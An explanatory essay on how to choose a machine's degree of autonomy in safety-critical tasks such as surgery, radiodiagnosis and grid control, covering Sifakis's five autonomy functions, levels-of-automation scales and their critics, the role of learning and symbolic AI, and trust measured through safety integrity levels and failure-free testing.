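# Choosing the degree of autonomy in safety-critical human-machine systems

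## What is a symbiotic human-machine system, and what are degrees of autonomy?

A symbiotic human-machine system is one in which people and machines share a task and each supplies what the other lacks. The system's degree of autonomy is how much of the work the machine does by itself in perceiving and modelling the situation, setting goals, planning and adapting. Designers have to choose this degree, and in some kinds of work a poor choice can kill a patient, ruin a firm or cause a nationwide blackout.

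Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, charted six tasks in *Autonomous Systems* (2019), the slides for a talk in Milan. The tasks are car driving, trading, brain surgery, radiodiagnosis (reading medical images for signs of disease), drug manufacturing and smart grids (electricity networks that computers help to run). He ranked them by how much harm an error would do and by how far one can trust a system to behave as expected. Next to the chart, he stated the design problem, which is to choose the right mix of "machine empowered" and "human-assisted" operation for each task.

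In radiodiagnosis, for example, software could mark a suspicious spot on a scan and leave the judgement to the radiologist, sort the day's scans so that the radiologist opens the urgent ones first, or issue reports on scans that look clear without a doctor seeing them. The same image analysis might serve in all three cases, but the software and the radiologist would divide the remaining work differently.

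### Automation and autonomy

A thermostat works unattended for years, so autonomy must mean more than working unattended. Sifakis (2018) examined the difference in *Autonomous Systems*, an earlier paper that the slides build on, by comparing machines ranging from very simple to very complicated. Three of them show the progression.

| Machine | Environment | Signals | How the machine arrives at an action | Goals |
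|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A room and a heater | Temperature; whether the heater is on | A two-state rule: on at the minimum temperature, off at the maximum | One, fixed |
| Automatic train shuttle | Coupled cars, their equipment and passengers | Numbers for position and speed; state of the equipment | A fixed controller for safety, plus commands computed during the trip to suit load and comfort | Many, fixed |
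| Self-driving car | Vehicles, obstacles, traffic signals and communication equipment | Data from several kinds of sensor, which need interpretation | Plans computed on the way from a model of the surroundings | Changing, sometimes in conflict |

The table is based on a general model of control, in which a machine's environment is a graph of states and arrows show how one state can lead to another. Some arrows represent actions the machine can choose, such as switching a heater on. Others are uncontrollable and represent events that happen whatever the machine does, such as the room losing heat. The goals specify bad states to avoid and a target state to reach. A plan is a part of the graph that contains no bad state, that no uncontrollable arrow leads out of, and in which the machine can reach the target by choosing the right actions.

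If the graph is finite, an algorithm can work out every such plan in advance, and the engineer can install the result as a fixed controller. This works for a thermostat, whose graph is tiny. For a car in traffic, the graph is practically endless, because other road users come and go unpredictably and traffic rules are hard to formalize. Nobody can write out that controller in advance, or even guarantee that a plan exists, so the car has to repeatedly compute plans a short way ahead from its current model of the road.

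Automation is a machine carrying out a fixed control rule for set goals in an environment whose signals need no interpretation. Autonomy is the capacity to reach a set of goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. The thermostat is clearly an example of automation and the car of autonomy. The shuttle is harder to classify. Sifakis counts an agent as autonomous if it uses at least one of five functions (perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation), and by that rule the shuttle's adjustments for load and comfort seem to give it a little autonomy on top of an automated safety core.

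Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) draw the line elsewhere. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, they credit even a thermostat with a good deal of independence within its narrow job. They point out that almost any machine looks autonomous if its task is small enough, and that no machine or person is competent at every task in every situation. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "autonomous" means. Sifakis looks at how the machine arrives at its actions, while Bradshaw and his co-authors look at whether it needs help in a particular setting.

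Bradshaw and colleagues separate two meanings of "autonomy" that Sifakis's definition combines. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine can have more of one than the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do, because a failure would have cost so much that a large team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They use "over-trust" for the opposite error, when a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify. The distinction is useful in critical work because an organisation can give a machine more freedom by changing a policy, but the change doesn't make the machine more capable.

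### Machine-empowered and human-assisted functions

For each function, operation is machine-empowered when the machine performs the function itself, and human-assisted when a person performs or completes it for the machine. Sifakis draws the degree of autonomy as a figure with five axes, one for each function. A designer raises autonomy along an axis by replacing human intervention in that function, and a system is fully autonomous only when the machine performs all five functions. Most factories are far from fully autonomous. Programmable controllers run the production line, while qualified staff supervise it and coordinate the whole operation.

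An aircraft can be at both ends of the range of autonomy, human-assisted and machine-empowered, within a few minutes. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, shows how people and machines support each other using the example of US Airways Flight 1549, which landed in the Hudson River in 2009 after losing thrust. The captain drew on his own mental model of the aircraft and its surroundings to choose between a nearby airport and the river, so the choice of goal was human-assisted. Much of the flying was machine-empowered. Pilots find it difficult to hold the right attitude for a landing without engines, and on an Airbus A320 the flight-control computers trim the plane, compute the best glide speed and adjust the pitch.

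It is therefore not always possible to say which of two systems is more autonomous. For example, one grid program might monitor the whole network and assess its condition but leave every switching plan to the operator, while another relies on the operator's assessment and computes the switching plan itself. Sifakis describes the comparison between agents with the same goals as a partial order. The natural reading is that system A ranks above system B only if the machine does at least as much in A as in B for every function, and more in at least one. Neither grid program ranks above the other, because the first does more of the perception and the second does more of the planning.

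### From Licklider's symbiosis to Sifakis's

The word "symbiosis" came into computing from biology. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with the fig tree, which only one species of insect pollinates. The insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so neither species can do without the other. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, wanted a partnership of that kind between people and computers, and he thought none yet existed.

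Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In the first, which he called "mechanically extended man" after an earlier author, a person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends the person's reach or sharpens their sight. In the second, "humanly extended machines", designers tried to automate everything but could not, so people did the remaining tasks. He called this second kind of system "semi-automatic" rather than symbiotic.

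He hoped for a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence was a record he had kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one proved little.

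His passing remark about rare events matters more for critical systems. He wrote that people would handle the very improbable situations, because the probabilities of all those situations together are often too large to neglect. For example, if a plant can fail in a thousand different ways, each with a one in ten thousand chance of happening on a given day, no single failure would seem worth programming for, but the operators should expect one about every ten days.

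Licklider expected human-machine symbiosis to be temporary, conceding that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually. He guessed that the useful period of symbiosis before then would last 15 years, but added that it might last 10 or 500.

Sifakis uses the word more loosely. In his slides, "symbiotic" autonomy means that autonomous systems collaborate harmoniously with human agents, and the chart of six tasks is headed "Symbiotic Systems". But he also describes such systems as the result of replacing human agents with machines step by step. If that process stops halfway, the people who remain may only hold the functions that nobody has managed to automate yet, which is Licklider's humanly extended machine. Whether a hospital or a control room has a symbiotic system therefore depends on how its designers chose the human share of the work, not on how many people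 remain.

*Symbiotic Autonomous Systems* (Dambrot, de Kerchove and colleagues, 2018), the second white paper from an initiative of the same name at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), uses "symbiotic" much more broadly. It covers prosthetic hands that adjust their own grip, deep brain stimulation, and a future "human 2.0" with a seamless mental link to the web. It also covers symbiosis among machines with no person involved, as in swarms of robots. Much of this is about altering the human being, whereas the six tasks on Sifakis's chart raise the narrower problem of how to divide a job between a person and a machine that remain separate.

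Inga, Ruess and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine Symbiosis*, reviewed earlier uses of the term "symbiosis" and found no clear consensus on its meaning. They propose a definition for people and machines in physical contact, such as a patient in a powered exoskeleton. Few systems in a hospital or a trading firm would meet its requirements, which are that each partner has an internal representation of the other's intentions, that the two can switch roles smoothly, and that together they outperform the sum of their separate efforts.

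### Three scales

Engineers wanted a way to say how much a machine does without describing the whole system each time. The best-known answer came from work on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation, which later authors usually reproduce in a shortened form:

| Level | What the computer does |
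|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
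| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options reach the person, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns after the machine acts. For critical work, the largest step is probably from level 5 to level 6. Suppose grid software proposes cutting power to a district, and the operator is busy on the telephone and doesn't respond. The district keeps its power at level 5 but loses it at level 6.

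A single number still doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage gets its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. An image-reading program might be highly automated in acquisition and analysis, slightly automated in decision selection and fully manual in action. They intended the model as a design tool, in which a proposed design is judged mainly by its effect on human performance, and also by the machine's reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. They stressed that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

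The four stages only partly match Sifakis's five functions. Acquisition and analysis roughly cover perception and reflection, and decision covers much of goal management and planning. Self-adaptation has no obvious counterpart, perhaps because few machines in 2000 changed their behaviour through learning once they were in service.

Cars have their own scale, from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. As Sifakis summarises it, level 0 is no automation. At level 1 the driver has help such as cruise control but must stay fully aware and in control. At level 2 the car manages both speed and steering under certain conditions. At level 3 the car also monitors the road, and the driver must be ready to respond to a request to intervene. At level 4 the driver doesn't need to be ready in limited areas or special circumstances such as traffic jams, and at level 5 the driver doesn't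 need to be ready anywhere.

The SAE scale measures both how much of the driving the car does and where it can do it. Up to level 3, the steps mainly move work from the driver to the car. Between levels 4 and 5, the division of work hardly changes, but it applies in more places. Level 3 is also the clearest case of Licklider's humanly extended machine, since the driver's remaining job is to wait for whatever the car cannot manage.

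### Do levels describe the right thing?

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) object in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that all such levels describe how independent the machine is, whereas the success of shared work depends on how the partners rely on each other. Their example is a system at about level 6, where the computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. The level describes the computer, but in practice the system works only if the person is already following events while the computer works, understands why it chose the action, knows how confident to be in it, and has some means of stopping it, though the table that defines the level lists no stop function.

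As a remedy, Johnson and his co-authors propose writing down, for each step, what the person needs from the computer and what the computer needs from the person. Some of these needs are hard constraints, such as an approval required before work can proceed. Others are soft, such as a progress report, a warning, or a note that conditions have changed. The work can go on without these, but Johnson and his co-authors think they distinguish great teams from good ones.

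They also doubt that a higher level always gives the machine a larger role in the decision. If a program narrows forty possible treatments to three and the doctor has no other way to learn of the other thirty-seven, the program has made most of the decision, even though offering a short list is only level 3 and seems a much smaller role than choosing.

Part of the trouble is that later authors applied the scale to whole systems, although the title of the 1978 table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson and colleagues note. They also kept only the short list from an original that ran to three pages, with separate columns for what the person and the computer do. Sheridan himself expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the scale. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, recommended that the department stop debating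 definitions of levels. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the task force reasoned that a mission consists of many functions that change and run at the same time, and that each can have a different division between person and computer at any moment.

Defenders of levels have a fair reply to some of these criticisms. Cummings grants that the scales are imperfect but says that nobody meant them as rigid design criteria. They gave engineers with no training in human behaviour an overview of the options and terms for debating them. They also helped weaken the older habit of assigning each task entirely to either the person or the machine. For instance, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes an experiment on a dynamic control task, run because researchers hoped that intermediate levels would keep operators involved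 and so better able to step in. Kaber later defended levels, arguing that they are convenient, that critics have nothing better to offer designers, and that SAE's adoption of a scale shows they are useful.

Levels of automation are harder to defend as predictors of performance. Replying to Kaber in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning returned to a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had seemed to support such predictions. Only four of the 18 used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, and examined the rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance on the main task. The correlation was zero in three of the five experiments, strongly negative in one (−0.816) and perfectly positive in the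 other.

Five studies are too few to rule out a pattern, and the two authors have doubts about the ranking method. They also accept that levels may predict performance well enough in simple settings. But in complex work such as brain surgery or grid control, a designer who picks "level 6" has no good evidence about how the operators will perform.

Practical experience supports this. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a working group's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that began with strict definitions of automation levels for their pilots. Several dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the other aids on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit a single scale of levels. Those airlines now let the pilot use whichever combination suits the situation. The SAE scale avoids some of this difficulty by excluding automatic emergency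 braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in how the car moves.

A level of autonomy is therefore a reasonable label for one decision, but it describes a critical system poorly. For example, "level 4" means that a radiodiagnosis program suggests a single finding, but it does not specify whether the radiologist studies the scan before or after seeing the suggestion, whether the program shows how uncertain it is, or what happens when the radiologist and the program disagree.

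## Why does autonomy that depends on knowledge need AI?

An autonomous machine needs AI for the parts of its work that nobody can write down as rules, most clearly for interpreting images and other ambiguous signals. Sifakis claimed more broadly in his Milan slides that autonomous systems use so much knowledge that they "cannot be effectively implemented without massive use of AI-based techniques". AI here includes both machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from examples, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit facts and rules. How much of either a machine needs depends on what it has to compute in each of the five functions.

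### Unexpected bleeding, one function at a time

Suppose a robot is removing a tumour from a patient's brain when a small vessel starts to bleed. Whether a robot should be allowed to do this surgery is a separate question.

All five functions draw on a store of knowledge. In the 2018 version of Sifakis's design, engineers fill part of the store in advance with the types of object the machine may meet, how each type behaves, maps of the surroundings, and the machine's goals. The machine adds the rest while it runs, for example by estimating quantities that nobody could know beforehand. The robot's store might hold the patient's scans, the properties of arteries and veins, and the two kinds of goal that *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes. An invariant goal, such as keeping the blade away from a major artery, has to hold at every moment. The robot can drop a transient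 goal, such as removing the tumour, once it has completed it.

Perception takes in the camera image, the force on the instrument and the patient's blood pressure. From these raw signals it computes that the dark patch is blood and not a shadow, where the patch is, and whether it is growing. It outputs a short list of objects with their positions and states, in terms that match entries in the store.

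Reflection uses that list to update the robot's model of its surroundings. The blood now hides the vessel, so reflection has to fill in the hidden area using the scans, which might show two vessels running underneath. The model also covers what could happen next. This includes actions the robot could take, such as applying suction, pressing on the tissue or sealing a vessel, and changes it can't control, such as faster bleeding or a shift in the tissue.

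Goal management uses the model and the list of goals to select a compatible set. Cutting further is no longer compatible with staying clear of an artery that the camera can't see, so the robot suspends the removal of the tumour and adopts a transient goal of stopping the bleeding.

Planning turns the selected goals into actions. Because the bleeding may change at any moment, the plan has to branch: apply suction, then seal the vessel if it comes into view, or press and look again if it doesn't. The robot carries out only the first action before the cycle starts again with new images. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) puts one cycle at about a tenth of a second for safe driving, whereas reaching a destination may take hundreds of thousands of cycles. Unfinished goals therefore carry over, and any new goal has to be compatible with them.

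Self-adaptation deals with the possibility that the robot's knowledge is wrong. If a third vessel bleeds within ten minutes, the tumour probably bleeds more easily than the robot had estimated. The self-adaptation function raises that estimate and adds a goal of sealing vessels before cutting near them.

Sifakis has revised this fifth function more than the others, which suggests that it is the least settled part of the design. He and Harel call it knowledge management. The 2026 paper groups the functions into three modules, and a "proactive" module handles much of this one. That module monitors the machine's own condition and, for example, sets a goal of recharging when the battery runs low. Sifakis describes coping with situations that nobody anticipated as the hardest kind of adaptation, because the machine has to detect a gap in its own knowledge before it can fill it.

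### Why a rule works for a thermostat but not for a tumour edge

*AI* (Sifakis, 2023), a set of slides for a November talk in Vienna, sets the limits in the thermostat's two-state rule at 18 and 22 degrees. The rule is about temperatures, which the thermometer supplies, so it is complete, and anyone can check every case in a minute.

A camera over an open skull records millions of pixel values, none of which identifies a tumour by itself. To find the tumour's edge, a programmer would have to specify which combinations of values count as tumour. A surgeon could offer hints about colour and texture, but the programmer would then need a rule for "slightly greyer" that still worked under a different lamp, through a film of blood and in the next patient. The rule would need exceptions for such conditions, and those would probably need further exceptions.

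Sifakis uses cats and dogs to make the same point in the Milan slides. Nobody can formally specify how dogs and cats look different, so developers show a neural network many pictures of both. The network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this over many layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels people gave the pictures. For a tumour edge, the labels might come from surgeons or laboratory analysis of the tissue.

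A trained network is a mathematical function, so in theory an engineer could work out how its output depends on its inputs. According to Sifakis, this succeeds only for small networks with simple components. In a large network, nobody can find a line of code that defines "tumour edge", and nobody wrote a definition before training. Engineers therefore have nothing exact to prove the network correct against and have to rely on tests, despite their limits.

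Perception can be built without machine learning, as Sifakis acknowledged in 2018. Designers can sometimes change the signal that the sensors receive. If they fix reflective markers to a surgical instrument, cameras can locate it by geometry, without a learned model of its appearance. A factory can put barcodes on its containers for the same reason. This approach doesn't help with tumours or pedestrians, which have no such markers.

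### How well different kinds of knowledge can be justified

Sifakis defines knowledge as "truthful" information that someone uses to understand or predict a situation or to solve a problem. He puts mathematical knowledge at the top for truthfulness. At the other extreme is empirical knowledge, which works in practice without a theory to support it, and he includes both common sense and the output of machine learning in it. Sifakis (2023), in *AI*, slides for an earlier talk in Vienna that July, compares the evidence that people can give for different claims:

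| Claim | How people check it | Strength of evidence, according to Sifakis |
|---|---|---|
| A flight controller meets its safety requirements | Automated analysis of test runs chosen with a mathematical model | Conclusive |
| The planets move as Newton's theory predicts | Measurements compared with the theory | Conclusive |
| A population responds to a vaccine | Clinical trials | Statistical |
| A network distinguishes cats from dogs | People judge its answers, with no established method for choosing the pictures | Possibly statistical |
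| A chatbot answers questions correctly | People judge its answers by subjective criteria | Not objective |

Some of these ratings are debatable. "Conclusive" is generous to Newton's theory, since Mercury's orbit departs slightly from its predictions. Still, physicists know where the theory stops working, and people usually don't know this about a trained network. The rating for chatbots is too harsh for plain questions of fact. Sifakis accepted in 2026 that people can check an answer such as the name of a capital city without ambiguity. The evidence for the flight controller also depends on how closely the mathematical model matches the real aircraft.

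*Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, a lecture abstract by Sifakis, classifies knowledge by how widely it applies as well as by its truthfulness. Newton's laws cover both a falling apple and an orbiting moon, while a neural network trained on one hospital's scans may only work on similar scans.

Knowledge can be useful even when its justification is weak. Most of the knowledge that people rely on is empirical. For example, a surgeon who recognises the edge of a tumour can't prove from axioms that it is there. Sifakis expects machine learning to produce a new kind of knowledge, somewhere between science and unspoken experience. It would predict complex phenomena such as economies, but with little understanding of why the predictions work. He thinks people should pause before basing critical decisions on it.

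Symbolic AI and machine learning supply different parts of what the knowledge store needs. A symbolic program holds statements such as "rain makes roads slippery" and derives conclusions from them, so an engineer can trace each conclusion to its premises. But someone has to supply the statements, and Sifakis considers it practically impossible to extract all of people's common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that parents are older than their children. Machine learning avoids some of that work by finding patterns in examples, but it stores them as weights that nobody can read as statements.

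His example of the difference is a stop sign partly covered in snow. People recognise it because its size, colour and upright position fit their concept of a stop sign, whereas he says a network needs training on stop signs in all possible weather conditions. This overstates the contrast, because networks do generalise to pictures they weren't trained on. The difficulty for a critical system is that its designers can't be sure how far the network will generalise.

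The program also has to connect the two kinds of knowledge. When the robot's camera detects a dark red patch, the program has to find the relevant entries in the store, and Sifakis describes two ways to do this. One stores each entry as a list of numbers, with similar lists for entries that have similar meanings, and retrieves the closest matches. This is fast and works with messy data, but it doesn't show why an entry was retrieved. It might return notes on other dark red patches, including some unrelated to bleeding.

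The other way is to store a graph of things and the relations between them. A query for every vessel within five millimetres of the patch would return an exact answer that an engineer could check. However, queries become slower as the graph grows, and something has to formulate the right one first. That requires the machine to determine what matters in a given situation, a difficulty that Sifakis calls the "framing problem" and regards as unsolved. In his view, hybrids of the two methods add complexity without removing the conflict between precision and speed.

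### How much of a critical system needs AI?

Many critical functions run on conventional control. According to the Milan slides, machines already handle anti-lock braking, aircraft landing, train driving and industrial process control, and automated systems have either a simple decision process or a small impact when they fail. Brake and landing failures can kill people, so those two systems must have a simple decision process. An anti-lock brake controller compares wheel speeds and eases the pressure on any wheel about to lock. Its inputs are numbers, and engineers understand skidding tyres well enough to write the rule.

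Autonomous systems also contain conventional parts. Sifakis cites a method from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, for calculating the minimum safe distance between two cars. The calculation involves no learning, although a car may well use a learned system to measure its actual distance from the other car.

So a task needs AI when its signals are ambiguous, or when its surroundings are too varied and unpredictable for engineers to work out the responses in advance. Being critical is not enough by itself. By this test, the tasks on Sifakis's chart need AI for different reasons. Radiodiagnosis is mostly perception, so it depends heavily on learning. Trading programs and grid controllers receive many of their inputs as numbers, which are easier to interpret than it is to predict what other traders, power stations and the weather will do. In drug manufacturing, conventional controllers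 can hold a vessel at a set temperature, and AI might help only with the less predictable parts of the process.

The word "massive" is also hard to reconcile with what Sifakis wrote a year before the slides, when he called machine learning essential for autonomy but able to meet "only a small portion of the needs" of designing autonomous systems. The two statements are compatible if "AI-based techniques" includes symbolic reasoning and search as well as learning, or if "massive" describes how much perception depends on learning rather than how many functions do. It would be wrong to claim that every function of an autonomous machine needs machine learning.

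### The case for symbolic parts

In his September 2026 paper, Sifakis argues that learning has largely solved perception but has not given machines reliable reasoning. He describes three ways developers hope to achieve it. The first is to train ever larger models on more data until reasoning emerges. He calls this a "technically unfounded gamble", though he supports that judgement only with a personal communication. The second is to build "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will develop. He values these but objects that predicting what might happen doesn't determine what the machine should do. He favours the third, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

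His main argument is about planning. A safe plan has to allow for every event the machine can't control. He examines two methods of getting plans from language models. Chain of Thought has the model write out its reasoning step by step, and Tree of Thoughts has it explore several lines of reasoning and back up from bad ones. He says the final plan in both is a single sequence of actions, worked out without feedback from a changing environment.

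Instead of following the whole sequence, the machine could take one step, look again and make a new plan, as Sifakis's agent does. This would answer much of the objection, but not all of it. Suppose the quickest plan takes the blade between two hidden vessels. If one bursts when the blade is already there, the robot may have no safe action left, however fast it replans. To avoid this, the planner has to account for a possible burst before the blade moves.

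Sifakis also doubts that reinforcement learning can guarantee safety. This method trains a system by trial and error, and its standard form maximises the average reward. Suppose one way of operating earns 10 points on every run, and a faster way earns 11 but causes an accident once in 1,000 runs, with a penalty of 500 points. The faster way averages 11 − 500/1,000 = 10.5 points, so the system learns to use it. If the designers raised the penalty above 1,000 points, the system would learn to use the slower way instead. But a penalty can only discourage accidents that occur in training, and the system may still break the safety rule in a situation it has never encountered.

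In his third argument, he distinguishes being able to do a task from doing it reliably. He reports that language models are generally right less than 90 per cent of the time when they translate ordinary questions into database queries. Even at 90 per cent, a job that needs ten correct queries would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). For the job to succeed nine times out of ten, each query would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

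This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Checking helps a great deal. If a checker catches nine out of ten wrong queries, never rejects a right one, and allows one more attempt with the same 90 per cent chance of success, each query succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.981. The ten-query job then succeeds about 82 per cent of the time, which may be good enough for an office assistant whose work someone reviews. For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis wants failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous operation, and a successful demonstration provides almost no evidence that a system meets that standard.

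The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and some of its evidence is old for a fast-moving field. The two planning methods date from 2022 and 2023, so their weaknesses are poor evidence of what the best systems can do in late 2026. The points about branching plans and average rewards are stronger because they concern what a method guarantees, not how well a particular model performs.

### The case for learning the whole task

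An end-to-end system uses learning for the entire path from sensors to actions. In a car, a network would receive camera images and produce steering and braking commands without a separate, hand-designed model of the road.

The best argument for this approach is that rules fail in decisions as well as in perception. The Milan slides list 28 skills that a self-driving car needs, including responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. Writing a rule for that seems about as hard as writing one to identify the edge of a tumour. Sifakis and Harel report that some developers therefore reject rigorous methods as inherently inadequate for systems this complex, and that others accept the risks because they expect such great benefits.

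A design with separate parts can also lose information. If perception passes on only "pedestrian, four metres away, standing still", the planner has no information about the turn of the head that suggests the person is about to step into the road. Training the whole system together lets such details influence the action even if no engineer thought to list them. Learning also now handles language well, which people once doubted it could do. Sifakis himself asked in 2023 whether learning from data might replace some symbolic reasoning, and pointed to language models that were opening the way to efficient solutions.

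End-to-end learning makes failures hard to explain. If an end-to-end robot seals the wrong vessel, engineers can't easily find out whether it misidentified the vessel or chose badly between vessels it had identified correctly. With separate functions, they can inspect the model that the planner used. Sifakis and Harel consider this lack of explanation a key barrier to using end-to-end learning in critical systems.

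A system that plans symbolically still depends on learning, however. Sifakis's method for proving that an autonomous system behaves correctly assumes that the sensors and the perception function are flawless. If perception places an artery two millimetres from its true position, even a perfect planner will produce a plan that is safe only for the brain in its model. For this reason, the Milan slides propose a compromise. A learned component recognises the type of situation, and a protocol that engineers have designed from a model controls the response, while monitors check the system as it runs. Engineers could then analyse each protocol in advance, but the robot would still depend on learned perception to select the right one.

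## When can a machine be trusted with a critical task?

Sifakis holds that people can trust a simple automated system with a task if its trustworthiness matches the task's criticality, meaning the harm an error would do. Engineers must be able to demonstrate this trustworthiness, which includes coping with errors, failures and attacks. He adds that an autonomous system doing complex critical work must also collaborate well with human operators. Matching trustworthiness to criticality is already hard, because a machine may be safe enough for a critical task long before anyone has the evidence to show it.

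### The automation frontier

Sifakis charts tasks by trustworthiness and criticality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A boundary he calls the automation frontier separates the "trusted system" region from the "trusted human" region. The more critical a task is, the more trustworthy a machine has to be for the task to fall on the system's side. Engineers can therefore move a task across the frontier by improving the machine or the evidence that it can be trusted, or by changing the task so that an error does less harm, for example by adding a check before an irreversible step.

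Sifakis lists drone flight control, targeted advertising, cotton harvesting and can manufacturing among the tasks that machines already do. Teaching, nursing, investing and system design are among those still left to people, because they require someone to understand the situation well and manage several goals at once.

Sifakis names two factors that shift the frontier. The first is performance: when little is at stake, people accept lower quality in exchange for speed or low cost. An advertising program that often picks the wrong advertisement may still be worth using if it serves millions of people cheaply. The second is bias, meaning that people accept human error more readily than machine failure. In *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics*, a report on Sifakis's Heidelberg lecture, Douglas (2019) writes that people are less forgiving when an autonomous system causes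 a death or a serious accident than when a person does.

Holding a machine to a higher standard than people is sometimes a mistake. If people doing a job cause ten deaths a year and a machine would cause six, keeping the machine out means four more deaths a year. But there are two good reasons to demand more of the machine. A fault in its software is present in every copy, so many copies may fail in the same way before anyone can correct them. Also, the six deaths are a forecast, unlike the recorded ten, and if the evidence for that forecast is weak, the true number could be sixty.

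The chart also has no axis for how reliable people are, so a task could stay with people who do it badly. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), surgeons' work is quite failure-prone, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk, partly by operating where surgeons can't. The machine's record should therefore be compared with that of the people who would otherwise do the work. Whether the machine or the person is more reliable may also vary from case to case, which is the reason for deferral, where a machine passes a case to a person because its own expected error is too high.

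### Units for the two axes

If two engineers rate a grid controller's trustworthiness at 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 that has no units, no measurement will show which of them is right. But safety engineers do have units for both axes.

Severity classes can be used to rate how critical a task is. A common set has four: negligible (minor injuries at worst), marginal (major injuries), critical (one death) and catastrophic (several deaths). These classes only cover harm to people, so a trading firm would need a scale based on money, and a grid operator might use the number of customers without power and the length of the outage.

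Engineers use failure rates to measure trustworthiness. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable control systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level is assigned to each safety function, such as shutting down an overheating vessel, rather than to a whole plant.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function works continuously or often | Probability of failure when needed, if that is at most once a year |
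|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The required level depends on how often the danger arises as well as how severe the accident would be. Suppose a vessel overheats once every ten years, and would explode if nothing shut it down. If the company and its regulator will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years, the shutdown function may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in SIL 3. If the vessel overheated only once in a thousand years, the function could fail once in 20 demands, and SIL 1 would be enough, even though the explosion would be just as deadly.

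Sifakis's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour is the upper limit on the failure rate for SIL 4. Civil aviation is stricter, requiring fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requirement is less excessive than it sounds. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

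Failure rates don't cover everything in Sifakis's definition of trustworthiness. They are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare input that makes the system fail. A SIL label can also mislead. The standard recommends software development practices for each level. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their paper after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it astonishing that engineers still disagreed on what following those practices shows about a system's actual dependability.

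### How much failure-free testing is enough?

Suppose a machine has the same unknown probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is just under 3 per cent. A machine with a failure probability above that bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. The machine's true failure probability may be lower than the bound, or even zero. The same arithmetic limits what a small surgical trial with no deaths can show about the risk of death.

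For a machine that works continuously, the calculation uses hours instead of trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after *t* hours without failure is about 3/*t* per hour. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes about 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or 34,000 years for one machine. Even showing the upper limit of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ per hour, takes about 34 years.

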